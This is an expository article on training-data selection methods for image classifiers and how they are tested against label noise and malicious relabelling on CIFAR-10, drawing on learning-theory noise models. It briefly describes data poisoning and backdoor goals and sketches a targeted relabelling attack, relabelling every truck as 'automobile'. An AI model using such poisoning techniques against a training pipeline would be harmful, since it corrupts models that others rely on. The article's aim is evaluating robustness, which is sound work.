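# Label noise and malicious relabelling as a robustness test for training-data selection methods

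## Selecting training data, wrong labels and data poisoning

Training-data selection means picking part of a data set and training a machine-learning model on that part alone. Researchers also call it "data pruning", after the examples they discard, or "coreset selection", after the ones they keep. Training on millions of images takes time, memory and electricity, and many of the images are redundant, so a well-chosen fraction can yield nearly the same model with far less computation. Most selection methods rely on the labels being correct, but often some are wrong, either by accident or because someone deliberately mislabelled them. Researchers therefore test selection methods by corrupting labels on purpose and measuring the effect on a model trained on the selected data.

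### Labels, loss, gradients and features

A labelled training set $T$ is a list of $N$ pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input, such as a photograph, and $y$ is its label, the class that a person or program has assigned to it. Selection methods are usually tested on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks.

A neural network turns an image into one probability per class, and the loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class:

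$$\ell(x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$$

A probability of 0.9 on the labelled class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The loss is calculated from the assigned label even when that label is wrong, so a photograph of a cat labelled "truck" produces a large loss once the network has learned to recognise cats.

The network's behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights $w$. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training takes a small batch $B$ of examples, adds up their gradients and moves the weights a little the other way:

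$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \sum_{(x,y)\in B} \nabla_w\, \ell(x,y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. An example with a larger gradient moves the weights further. A full training run takes many epochs, or passes through the whole training set.

The network condenses each image into a few hundred numbers just before producing its output. These numbers are the image's coordinates in a feature space, where images that the network processes similarly lie close together. Several selection methods use only distances in this space.

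### The selection task

A selection method receives $T$ and a kept fraction $k$, and returns a subset $S$ with $k \cdot N$ examples. The ideal subset is the one whose trained model, $\theta_S$, has the lowest expected loss on new data from the distribution $P$ that the task comes from:

$$S^* = \underset{S \subset T,\ |S| = kN}{\arg\min}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell(x,y;\theta_S)\right]$$

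This is essentially the definition in the survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025), restated in terms of the share kept instead of the share removed. Nobody can solve the problem by trying every subset, because there are far too many and each would need its own training run. Every practical method replaces the expected loss with a quantity that is easier to compute, and the families of methods differ in which quantity they use.

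### The main families of selection method

Random choice keeps every example with the same probability, $k$. It takes almost no computation and is surprisingly hard to beat. *DeepCore* (Guo, Zhao and Bai, 2022) compared the popular methods under identical settings on clean CIFAR-10, where a network trained on all the data reached 95.6% accuracy. Training on a random half of the data gave 93.3%, and training on a random tenth gave 75.7%. With a tenth of the data, only two of the other methods beat random choice, both by less than the spread between runs.

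Geometric methods use positions in feature space. Herding adds examples one at a time, always the one that brings the average position of the kept set closest to the average of the full set. Chen, Welling and Smola (2012), in *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding*, showed that the error of such a summary can shrink in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ points, against $1/\sqrt{n}$ for random draws. k-Center Greedy, which Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, brought to deep networks, tries to leave no example far from a kept one: at each step it adds the point that lies farthest from everything kept so far. (The "k" in its name counts the kept points and is not the kept fraction.)

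Hardness scores rank examples by how badly the network handles them early in training, and the method keeps the top of the ranking. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced two. GraNd is the expected length of an example's gradient, and EL2N is the expected length of the error vector, the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the labelled class and 0 elsewhere:

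$$\text{GraNd} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_w \ell(x,y)\rVert_2 \qquad \text{EL2N} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x) - y\rVert_2$$

The expectation is taken over repeated training runs, and Paul and colleagues averaged ten. Using EL2N, they dropped the easier half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. However, selecting hard examples helps only when a large share of the data is kept. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, GraNd beat random selection at $k$ = 50%, with 94.6% accuracy, but fell far behind it at $k$ = 10%, with 52.7%.

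The forgetting method keeps the examples that a network forgets most often during training. A forgetting event happens when the network classifies an example correctly at one check and wrongly at the next. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) found that about 31% of CIFAR-10 images are never forgotten once learned, and that training can do without a large share of the least forgotten images.

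Other methods look for examples near the decision boundary, the surface at which the predicted class changes. *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks* (Ducoffe and Precioso, 2018) introduced DeepFool selection, which searches for the smallest change to each image that flips the network's prediction and keeps the images for which that change is smallest. *Active Learning by Acquiring Contrastive Examples* (Margatina, Vernikos and colleagues, 2021) introduced CAL, a method devised for text that keeps examples whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of their neighbours in feature space. Both methods, like the deep-network version of k-Center Greedy, come from active learning, the problem of deciding which unlabelled examples are worth paying an annotator to label.

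Craig and GradMatch are gradient-matching methods. They pick a subset of the training data and weight each example in it so that the weighted sum of the subset's gradients approximates the sum over the full set. A training step on the subset then changes the network roughly as a step on the full set would. Glister is a bilevel method, which uses two nested optimisations. The inner one trains a model on a candidate subset, and the outer one looks for the subset whose model does best on separate validation data.

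The last family builds on submodular functions, which assign a value to a whole set and obey a law of diminishing returns: adding an example to a small set raises the value at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Facility Location measures coverage. For each example in $T$ it takes the similarity to the closest kept example, and it adds these up:

$$f(S) = \sum_{x\in T}\ \max_{x'\in S}\ \text{sim}(x,x')$$

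GraphCut aims instead to avoid redundancy among the kept examples. For functions like Facility Location, whose value never falls as the set grows, adding the best example at each step reaches at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of the highest possible value. This guarantee does not extend to the accuracy of a model trained on the subset.

### Label noise and data poisoning

Label noise means errors in the labels of a training set. It can arise without anyone intending harm, as when annotators misread images or follow unclear instructions, or when automatic labelling programs make mistakes. Some errors are roughly random, and others follow a pattern, such as confusing cats with dogs. The noise rate ε is the share of training examples whose label is wrong.

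Data poisoning does. A poisoner alters training data in order to change what the finished model does, and may alter the labels, the inputs or both. Poisoners differ in what they are after:

- Lower overall accuracy. The attacker wants a model that is bad at its job, and any victim who measures accuracy will notice the damage.
- One chosen error. The attacker wants a particular input misclassified, say one person's photograph or one piece of spam, and would prefer that everything else kept working. On a test set of 10,000 images, one extra mistake moves accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point.
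- A backdoor. The attacker plants a hidden rule: when a trigger appears in the input, such as a small coloured patch, the model gives the attacker's answer. On inputs without the trigger it can behave normally.

Accuracy on ordinary test data thus registers the first kind of attack and can miss the other two altogether.

A claim that a selection method withstands poisoning means little without a threat model. The threat model states what the attacker knows (the training images, the type of network, the selection method and its settings), what the attacker can change (how many examples, and whether the labels, the inputs or both), and what the attacker wants. A dishonest annotator, for instance, can assign any label to the images in one batch but cannot edit the images, and may not know that anyone will prune the data afterwards. Someone who posts doctored pictures for a web crawler to collect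 controls the pixels but has little control over the labels. A method that stops one of these attackers might not stop the other.

Work on data selection often fails to distinguish label noise from data poisoning. *SubZeroCore* (Moser, Nauen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a selection method that requires no training, explains poisoned data as "data with noisy annotations or outliers" and describes randomly altering 10% of labels as malicious relabelling. Random relabelling, which changes the labels of randomly chosen examples, resembles an attack in that somebody changes the labels deliberately. As a threat model, however, it assumes a weak attacker, who may alter a fixed share of the labels but uses no knowledge of the images, the network or the defence. In attacker-chosen relabelling, the attacker picks the labels to do a particular harm or to get past a particular defence.

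### Why selection is exposed to wrong labels

The formal task assumes clean data, because it treats the pairs in $T$ as draws from the distribution $P$ on which the model will have to perform, with $y$ as the true class. The survey by Moser and colleagues concludes that researchers developed and tuned most selection methods under this assumption, usually without stating it. *HyperCore* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) also criticises methods that ignore annotation errors. The assumption also underlies the theory behind k-Center Greedy, which Sener and Savarese justify with a bound on the loss over the full data set. The bound requires that class probabilities change smoothly between neighbouring inputs and that the trained model fits every kept label perfectly, so that each kept example can stand in for the examples around it. If a kept example's label is wrong, a perfect fit teaches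 the model the wrong class for that neighbourhood.

Wrong labels affect methods that prefer hard examples more directly, because a wrong label makes an easy image look hard. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". The length of the error vector is about 0.14 if the label is "cat" and about 1.27, nine times as much, if the label is "dog". Toneva and colleagues saw the same effect in learning histories when they randomly changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels. The most forgotten examples were the mislabelled ones, and no mislabelled example went through training unforgotten. Paul and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N and trained on a window holding 40% of the images, which they slid up the ranking. Even on clean data, the best window left out roughly the 500 highest-scoring images, and it left out more after they randomised 10% of the labels.

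Wrong labels can also affect methods that never look at an example's own label. These methods need features or predictions, which in the benchmark by Guo and colleagues come from a network trained for ten epochs on the whole labelled set, errors included. The benchmark also keeps the same number of examples from every class, so a cat labelled "truck" can take a place reserved for trucks.

Small subsets make all of this worse. With ε = 10%, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 wrong labels among 50,000. A random tenth of the data contains about 500 of them in 5,000 examples, so its subset contamination, the share of kept examples with wrong labels, is still about 10%. A method that ranks mislabelled examples highest could fill the entire subset with them. The worst possible contamination is ε/k, capped at 100%, and it rises as the kept fraction k falls. The survey's experiment with these same proportions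 seems to have come close to this worst case. A network trained on GraNd's selection reached 10.6% accuracy, about what guessing among ten classes would give, while random selection reached 67.8%.

That experiment follows the usual pattern in this line of work. Researchers first assign wrong labels to a fixed share of the training examples. They compute the method's scores on the corrupted data, typically with a briefly trained network, and keep the fraction $k$ of examples that the method ranks best. Then they train a new network on the kept examples, including any with wrong labels, and measure its accuracy on test images with uncorrupted labels. They compare this accuracy with the method's result on clean data to measure how much the corruption reduced it. They also compare it with the result from a random subset of equal size, drawn from the same corrupted data, to test whether the method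 does better than random selection.

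## How the labels are changed

Procedures for corrupting labels differ in which images they relabel and which wrong classes they assign. Both choices affect the result even at the same noise rate.

A noise transition matrix, $M$, describes a procedure compactly. Let $y$ be the true label of image $x$, and $\tilde y$ its label after the corruption. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that an image of class $i$ ends up with label $j$:

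$$M_{ij}(x) = \Pr(\tilde y = j \mid y = i,\ x)$$

With $C$ classes, the matrix has $C$ rows, each summing to 1. Its diagonal entries are the probabilities that images keep their true labels. The simpler procedures use the same matrix for every image, so the probabilities don't depend on $x$.

### Symmetric noise

Symmetric noise treats all images and all classes alike. The algorithm is short:

1. Pick $\varepsilon N$ of the $N$ training examples at random.
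2. Give each of them a new label, drawn at random from the $C-1$ wrong classes.
3. Keep the new labels fixed from then on.

The matrix has two distinct entries:

$$M_{ii} = 1-\varepsilon \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{\varepsilon}{C-1} \quad (j \neq i)$$

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. At ε = 10%, about 4,500 of the cat images keep their label and about 56 move to each of the other nine classes. Some researchers instead relabel each image with 10% probability, without fixing the total. The number of wrong labels then varies, but too little to matter much, with a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of about 67.

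A small change to step 2 matters more. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, drew each new label from all $C$ classes, including the true one. One draw in $C$ then returns the label that the image already had. If $r$ is the share of examples picked for relabelling, the matrix and the noise rate become

$$M_{ii} = 1 - r + \frac{r}{C} \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{r}{C} \qquad \varepsilon = r\,\frac{C-1}{C}$$

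If a researcher picks 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and replaces each label with one drawn at random from the nine wrong classes, all 5,000 new labels are wrong. If the draw includes all ten classes, about 500 images keep their original label, so only about 4,500 labels are wrong and the noise rate is about 9%. Reaching 10% would take about 5,556 picks. The gap shrinks as the number of classes grows. On average, half of the picked images keep their original label when there are two classes, and one in a thousand does when there are a thousand.

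The difference matters most for small subsets. If all 5,000 picked images get wrong labels, a subset holding a tenth of the data can be up to 100% contaminated. If 500 of them keep their correct labels, the maximum is 90%. The second procedure can also distort the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn corrupted example scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one. If the researcher counts all 5,000 picked images as corrupted, even a perfect detector of wrong labels gets about 0.95 instead of 1, because the 500 correctly labelled images rank no higher than other clean ones. "10% random labels" can describe either procedure, so readers need to know how the labels were drawn in each paper before comparing results.

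### Class-dependent and instance-dependent noise

Real mistakes seldom spread evenly over all the wrong classes. Class-dependent noise allows some confusions to be likelier than others. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, describe two common versions. One moves a label to the next class in the list with probability ε, and the last class wraps round to the first. The other divides the classes into pairs and swaps labels within each pair with probability ε. For four classes the matrices are

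$$M_{\text{next}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\varepsilon & \varepsilon & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1-\varepsilon & \varepsilon & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1-\varepsilon & \varepsilon\\ \varepsilon & 0 & 0 & 1-\varepsilon \end{pmatrix} \qquad M_{\text{pair}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\varepsilon & \varepsilon & 0 & 0\\ \varepsilon & 1-\varepsilon & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1-\varepsilon & \varepsilon\\ 0 & 0 & \varepsilon & 1-\varepsilon \end{pmatrix}$$

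The usual justification is that annotators confuse similar things, such as trucks and automobiles. Well-chosen pairs can reflect this confusion. The next-class version mostly does not, because CIFAR-10 lists its classes alphabetically rather than by similarity. Automobiles become birds, dogs become frogs and trucks become airplanes.

Concentrating the errors makes them more harmful at high noise rates. At ε = 40%, symmetric noise leaves 60% of the cats labelled "cat" and puts about 4.4% in each other class, so "cat" is still by far their most common label. Pairwise noise also leaves 60% labelled "cat", but gives the other 40% the same wrong label. The true label remains the most common one until ε reaches 50% under pairwise noise, and $(C-1)/C$ under symmetric noise with $C$ classes, which is 90% for ten classes.

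With instance-dependent noise, each image has its own transition matrix. A blurred cat might be relabelled "dog" with probability 0.4 and a sharp photograph of a cat with probability 0.01. Wei and colleagues list several ways of generating such errors, all of which rely on assumptions about how people make mistakes. One makes errors more likely near the decision boundary, which requires a trained model to locate the boundary. Another combines different transition matrices from different parts of an image, and a third sets a separate noise rate for each group of examples.

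### Errors made by real annotators

Wei and colleagues avoided such assumptions by paying people to label CIFAR-10 again. Their data set, CIFAR-10N, pairs the 50,000 original training images and their official labels with new labels from 747 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each job paid three cents for labelling ten images within two minutes. Three different workers did each job, taking 47 seconds on average. Workers who completed many jobs shared a bonus. Wei and colleagues blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed or regular pattern, and did not use the official labels to accept or reject work.

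From the three answers per image they built five sets of labels:

| Label set | How the label is chosen | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Majority vote; a random one of the three if all differ | 9.03% |
| Random 1 | First submitted answer | 17.23% |
| Random 2 | Second submitted answer | 18.12% |
| Random 3 | Third submitted answer | 17.64% |
| Worst | A wrong answer if any of the three is wrong, otherwise the true label | 40.21% |

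The Worst set contains real human mistakes, but no group of annotators would produce it, because selecting its labels requires knowing the true ones. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images but were all correct on only 59.79%. On about 240 images, three people independently chose the same wrong class, so no vote among them could have corrected the label.

Workers mostly confused classes that look alike. They confused trucks with automobiles most often, at rates of about 25–30%, and animals mainly with other animals. Other errors were rarer and more evenly spread. The errors also depended on who did the labelling. Wei and colleagues had split the images at random into ten batches of 5,000, yet in the Worst set the noise rate was 59% in one batch and 30% in another. Differences between images cannot explain such a gap in batches this large. They suspect that more careless or bad-faith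 workers took part in the worse batch. Corrupting each image independently does not reproduce this clustering of errors within batches.

To test whether the errors depended on the image as well as its class, Wei and colleagues grouped each class's images into five clusters by their position in a network's feature space. They calculated how often each cluster's images received each wrong label, then did the same for synthetic labels with the same overall class-to-class rates. The human error rates varied much more between clusters than the synthetic ones did (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). This p-value overstates the certainty because the ten repetitions behind it reused the same human labels, but the training results also suggest that the errors depended on the image. An ordinary network reached 77.7% accuracy when trained on the Worst labels and 9 percentage points more when trained on the matching synthetic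 labels. The gap was 4.4 points for the Aggregate labels.

Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to people's tendency to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images, where a network memorises the wrong label more easily. Symmetric noise may therefore overstate the performance of selection methods that rely on wrong labels being easy to distinguish. However, Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) found in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* that wrong labels in CIFAR-10N also mostly have higher losses than correct ones after brief training, so human errors are still distinguishable to some degree.

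### An experiment on memorisation

The selection papers that mention malicious relabelling cite Zhang and colleagues for the procedure, but that work was about memorisation. Zhang and colleagues asked why neural networks do well on new images although they often have far more weights than training examples. Traditional explanations relied on limits to what a model can fit. To test these explanations, Zhang and colleagues replaced every image's label with a random class, which left no pattern to learn, and trained standard networks on the result with the same training settings.

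On CIFAR-10, a small version of the Inception network trained on random labels reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.8% on the test images, about what guessing would give. With true labels and the same settings, it reached 85.8% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Standard measures against overfitting, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, often did not stop networks from fitting random labels, although the AlexNet network failed to fit them when trained with weight decay.

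These results undermined several explanations. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a family of models can fit random labels, and theorists use it to bound the gap between training and test error. If the models fit random labels perfectly, the measure takes its maximum value and the bound places no useful limit on that gap.

Zhang and colleagues also tried intermediate levels of corruption, relabelling each CIFAR-10 image with a probability between 0 and 1. The networks fitted all the training labels at every level, including the wrong ones, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as corruption increased. At full corruption a tenth of the labels are still right by chance, but every entry of the transition matrix is 0.1, so the labels carry no information about the images.

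Later researchers used the experiment for similar purposes. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) examines whether networks also memorise when they learn from real data. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) still uses random labels, and reports that networks which have memorised the same labels can disagree substantially on unseen images. Adding random label errors predates all of this work. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, already called it a common paradigm in experimental machine learning.

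The experiment implies that a network trained for long enough will fit any wrong labels that a selection method keeps. However, Zhang and colleagues did not select subsets, and their experiment had no attacker. Random labels suited their purpose because they destroyed the connection between images and labels without favouring any particular wrong answer.

### What "malicious relabeling" refers to

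In *HyperCore*, Moser and colleagues say they adopt the "poisoning setup" of Zhang and colleagues, citing the 2021 reissue, and inject "label noise and malicious relabeling". The results describe only one kind of corruption, although the wording suggests two. In it, 10% of CIFAR-10's training labels are changed at random to incorrect classes. *SubZeroCore* also changes a random 10% of labels to incorrect classes, under a protocol that Moser and colleagues describe as similar to that of Zhang and colleagues. They conclude that their method improves resilience to "adversarial or noisy training conditions", but the experiment supports this only for noisy conditions.

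Both papers also differ from Zhang and colleagues by excluding the true class when they draw a new label. Redrawing 10% of the labels therefore gives 5,000 wrong ones, whereas the original procedure would have given about 4,500.

Other papers also use "malicious" loosely. Wei and colleagues describe symmetric noise as the case in which labellers "maliciously assign a random label". A worker who clicks at random to collect three cents acts in bad faith, but does not care what the trained model does.

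To test malicious relabelling in a sense that matters for security, the experiment would need a threat model, labels chosen to serve the attacker's aim and a measure of whether that aim succeeded. For example, an attacker who wants a model that cannot recognise trucks, and who may change 10% of CIFAR-10's labels, could label all 5,000 trucks "automobile". No example labelled "truck" would remain for a selection method to keep, so a model trained on any subset would misclassify practically every truck. The wrong labels would also be consistent and therefore easy to learn, so a search for unusually high losses would probably find few of them. Random relabelling at the same noise rate leaves about 4,500 trucks with the right label and scatters the rest over the other nine classes.

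This attack needs no knowledge of the network or the selection method. A stronger attacker with that knowledge could, for instance, flip the labels of the examples with the largest gradients or optimise the flips against a particular defence.

The difference can also be put as one between an average and a minimum. Let $z$ be one complete way of changing 10% of the labels, $Z$ the set of all such ways, and $A(z)$ the test accuracy after selection and training. Random relabelling estimates the first of these quantities, while an attacker bent on lowering accuracy looks for the second:

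$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{uniform}(Z)}\,[A(z)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{z \in Z} A(z)$$

For CIFAR-10, the number of elements in $Z$ has nearly 12,000 digits. A few random draws can estimate the average well but still come nowhere near the minimum.

### The noise models of learning theory

Learning theory has distinguished random from malicious errors since the 1980s. Its models describe how a learner receives examples and what an adversary may do to them:

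| Model | What decides which examples are corrupted | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance | The label, at random |
| Malicious noise | Chance | The input and the label, as the adversary likes |
| Nasty noise | The adversary, after seeing the whole data set | The input and the label, as the adversary likes |
| Huber contamination | Chance | The whole example, which comes from a distribution fixed in advance |

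Symmetric noise belongs in the first row. In *Learning from Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1987) studied two-class problems in which each label starts out correct and may then be flipped, independently of the others. They showed that learning remains possible as long as the flip rate is below one half, although it can take a great deal of computation. Intuitively, the correct label stays in the majority for every kind of input, so enough data eventually reveals it. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the corresponding limit is the 90% calculated above.

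Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, and Kearns and Li developed the theory in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Each time the learner asks for an example, it receives a genuine one with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Otherwise it receives an arbitrary example, possibly chosen by an adversary that has unlimited computing power and knows the rule to be learned, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li also mention faulty teachers and unreliable transmission equipment as sources of error, and they chose a worst-case model because such errors may follow no convenient pattern. By this definition, too, uniform random relabelling is not malicious noise in any interesting sense, because an adversary could choose it but would do more damage with other choices.

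Malicious noise imposes a much stricter limit on learning. As *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* recounts, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of $a$ once the malicious noise rate reaches $a/(1+a)$, however much data it has, unless the learning problem is trivial. The reason is that an adversary can concentrate the errors. Suppose two candidate rules disagree only on one kind of input, which makes up a share $a$ of the data. Genuine examples of that kind arrive at a rate of $(1-\varepsilon)a$. The adversary sends the same inputs with the opposite label, at a rate of up to ε. The two streams can cancel out when

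$$\varepsilon \geq (1-\varepsilon)\,a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \varepsilon \geq \frac{a}{1+a}$$

The learner then has no evidence for preferring the true rule, and choosing the other one gives an error rate of $a$. At ε = 10%, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of 11% or less. With random flips at the same rate, enough data can bring the error as close to zero as desired. This limit applies to the worst possible problem and does not predict accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it shows how much the adversary gains by choosing where the errors go.

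In the malicious model, the adversary can replace only examples selected at random, while in the nasty model it chooses which ones to replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for algorithms that run in a reasonable time. If an algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs, the models are essentially equivalent. If the distribution is known and fixed, then under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are some problems for which the tolerable rate of malicious noise is higher than that of nasty noise by an arbitrarily large factor. Choosing which examples to corrupt can therefore give an attacker a real advantage, and random relabelling removes that choice.

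Huber contamination comes from robust statistics. The data follow a mixture of the true distribution $P$ and an arbitrary distribution $Q$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,Q$$

In their analysis of data pruning, Horváth and colleagues assume an adversary who can look at the whole data set before choosing which examples to corrupt, but who can change only the labels. The adversary must commit to these changes before the researcher trains the networks that score the examples. Uniform flips and flips of the highest-gradient examples both satisfy this assumption, so a theorem based on it covers many attacks that a test with random labels never samples. It does not cover an attacker who changes labels after seeing the trained scoring networks.

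## How the test is run and scored

*HyperCore* and the survey by Moser and colleagues use the same protocol to test selection methods on CIFAR-10. The protocol uses DeepCore, the code library that Guo and colleagues released with their benchmark, and adds random label errors. Several seemingly minor settings in the protocol affect which methods appear robust.

### One run of the CIFAR-10 test

A run at ε = 10% starts by giving wrong labels to 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, chosen at random. For the survey, Moser and colleagues drew new errors every time they selected a subset, so the spread between their runs partly reflects which labels happened to be wrong. This matters mainly for tiny subsets. A random 0.1% of the data contains 50 images, of which five have wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of about two. A random 10% contains 500 wrong labels on average, with a standard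 deviation of about 20. Researchers can instead corrupt the data once and give every method the same copy, which makes the comparison between methods fairer but ties the result to one set of errors.

Next, the researcher trains a scoring network on the corrupted data for ten epochs. This network is a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network, and it supplies the predictions, features and gradients that the selection methods use. Ten epochs suit some methods better than others. Guo and colleagues varied the number of epochs on clean data and measured the accuracy of networks trained on the selected tenth of the data. GraNd reached 71.3% when the scoring network had trained for two epochs and 52.7% after ten, its lowest result among the eleven lengths they tried. Forgetting fell from 72.6% at two epochs to 67.0% at ten and 42.0% at 200. GraphCut did better with ten epochs (76.6%)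 than with two (68.3%). The type of scoring network also matters. GraNd reached 70.1% when an Inception-v3 network did the scoring and a ResNet-18 trained on the selected data.

When some labels are wrong, the length of this training has a further effect, because the loss on a mislabelled example is high until the network memorises the label. A hardness score could therefore rank the same mislabelled example near the top after ten epochs and much lower after 200.

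Using a scoring network trained on clean labels would change the test more fundamentally. A researcher might do this by accident by downloading a network trained on the original CIFAR-10. Such a network would more confidently classify a cat labelled "truck" as a cat. Hardness scores would then rank the image even higher, and a method that discards high-loss examples would find it more easily. The corruption would hardly affect methods that use only features or predictions. The results would not show how the methods work for someone who has only the corrupted labels.

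Features from networks trained on other data avoid this problem. In their survey, Moser and colleagues describe a shift towards such features, for example from CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and DINO, which learns from images without labels. Errors in CIFAR-10's labels cannot distort these features, and a practitioner could use them in practice. The comparison is fair only if every method that needs features gets the same ones, because otherwise a method can score higher just because its feature network is better.

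The selection method then picks the same number of images from each class, as defined by the corrupted labels. At $k$ = 10%, that is 500 images per class. Because symmetric noise does not spread the errors evenly over the classes, equal budgets lower the maximum contamination slightly, from 100% to about 98%. Equal budgets prevent a method from taking most of its images from a few difficult classes and leaving others nearly empty, but they also require as many images from a class with many wrong labels as from any other.

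A new, randomly initialised ResNet-18 trains on the kept images for 200 epochs in batches of 128, with random crops and mirror images. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls along a cosine curve. Because the number of epochs is fixed, a smaller subset also gets fewer training steps, about 7,800 at $k$ = 10% compared with 78,000 for the full data. Equalising the number of steps would separate the effect of less data from that of less training, but it would also repeat each kept wrong label ten times as often at $k$ = 10%.

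Finally, the researcher measures accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, which keep their original labels. The researcher should not use these images to choose settings, such as the length of the scoring run or when to stop training. Using a clean validation set for those choices is also a problem if the test is meant to represent someone who has no clean labels. Glister needs validation data to select training examples, so a clean validation set would give it correct labels that the other methods lack.

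With symmetric noise, however, corrupted validation labels are often good enough for choosing between settings. Suppose a model has true accuracy $a$ and its mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the validation labels. The accuracy that the researcher measures is then

$$\tilde a = (1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\,\frac{1-a}{C-1}$$

The second term covers cases where the model's wrong prediction matches the wrong label. At ε = 10% with ten classes, a model with 80% true accuracy scores 72.2%, and one with 70% scores 63.3%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher. An attacker who relabels trucks as automobiles in both the training and validation data can reverse this order, because models that learn the attacker's labels then score better.

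Moser and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. They tested twelve methods at eleven kept fractions, which takes 660 final training runs across the five seeds.

### Other protocols

Researchers often test their new selection methods under quite different conditions. *Refined Coreset Selection* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces LBCS, which searches for the smallest subset that still gives good accuracy. *Data Pruning via Moving-one-Sample-out* (Tan, Wu and colleagues) proposes MoSo, which favours examples whose gradients agree with the average gradient. *Robust Data Pruning under Label Noise via Maximizing Re-labeling Accuracy* (Park, Choi and colleagues) presents Prune4ReL, which chooses data for procedures that correct labels during training. *Probabilistic Multi-Source Data Selection via Learnable Categorical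 Priors* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ReSGD, which selects from several data sources jointly, with a separate budget for each.

| Test | Data and label errors | Amount kept | Model used for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCore protocol | CIFAR-10 with 10% symmetric noise | 0.1–90% | ResNet-18 trained for 10 epochs |
| LBCS, Xia and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST (60,000 small images of clothing) with 30% or 50% symmetric noise | At most 1,000 to 4,000 images (1.7–6.7%) | LeNet, a small network, trained on candidate subsets |
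| MoSo, Tan and colleagues | CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with 20% of labels redrawn from all classes | 20% and 30% | ResNet-50 trained for 50 epochs |
| Prune4ReL, Park and colleagues | Real errors in CIFAR-10N, CIFAR-100N, WebVision and Clothing-1M; 20% class-dependent noise in ImageNet | 20–80%; 1–20% for Clothing-1M; 5–40% for ImageNet | Warm-up training, usually for 10 epochs |
| ReSGD, Cai and colleagues | 20–80% noise, symmetric and pairwise | 200 examples | Model retrained on candidate subsets |

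Because of these differences, a ranking of methods from one test may not hold in another. With 18% wrong labels and $k$ = 80%, the contamination cannot exceed 22.5%, which is little worse than random selection, but it can reach 100% when a method keeps 200 examples from a large data set. The type of noise also matters. At ε = 80% with ten classes, true labels are still the most common under symmetric noise but not under pairwise noise, where no method could tell from the labels alone which class was right.

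Papers also differ in how they train the final model. Park and colleagues mostly used DivideMix and SOP+, two procedures that detect and correct suspicious labels during training. On CIFAR-10N's Random labels, a model trained on a random fifth of the data reached 75.6% accuracy with ordinary training and 87.5% with DivideMix. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the training procedure, so differences in accuracy between papers may reflect the training procedure more than the selection method.

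### Accuracy and accuracy lost

Accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly. It shows directly how useful the trained model is, but not whether a poor result comes from wrong labels, from a selection method that is weak even on clean data, or simply from having few images. To isolate the effect of the noise, researchers often report the accuracy lost against a clean run of the same method at the same kept fraction:

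$$\Delta = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{noisy}}$$

The loss in accuracy depends as much on the clean run as on the noisy one. For GraNd at $k$ = 10%, the survey by Moser and colleagues and *HyperCore* both report 10.6% accuracy under noise, but the survey reports a loss of 42.1 points and *HyperCore* reports 30.7. The noisy results match to the last decimal for every method and kept fraction that the two papers share, so they evidently come from the same runs. The losses differ because the papers use different clean baselines. Moser and colleagues copied the clean results of Guo and colleagues, in which GraNd reached 52.7%, while the baseline in *HyperCore* is 41.3%.

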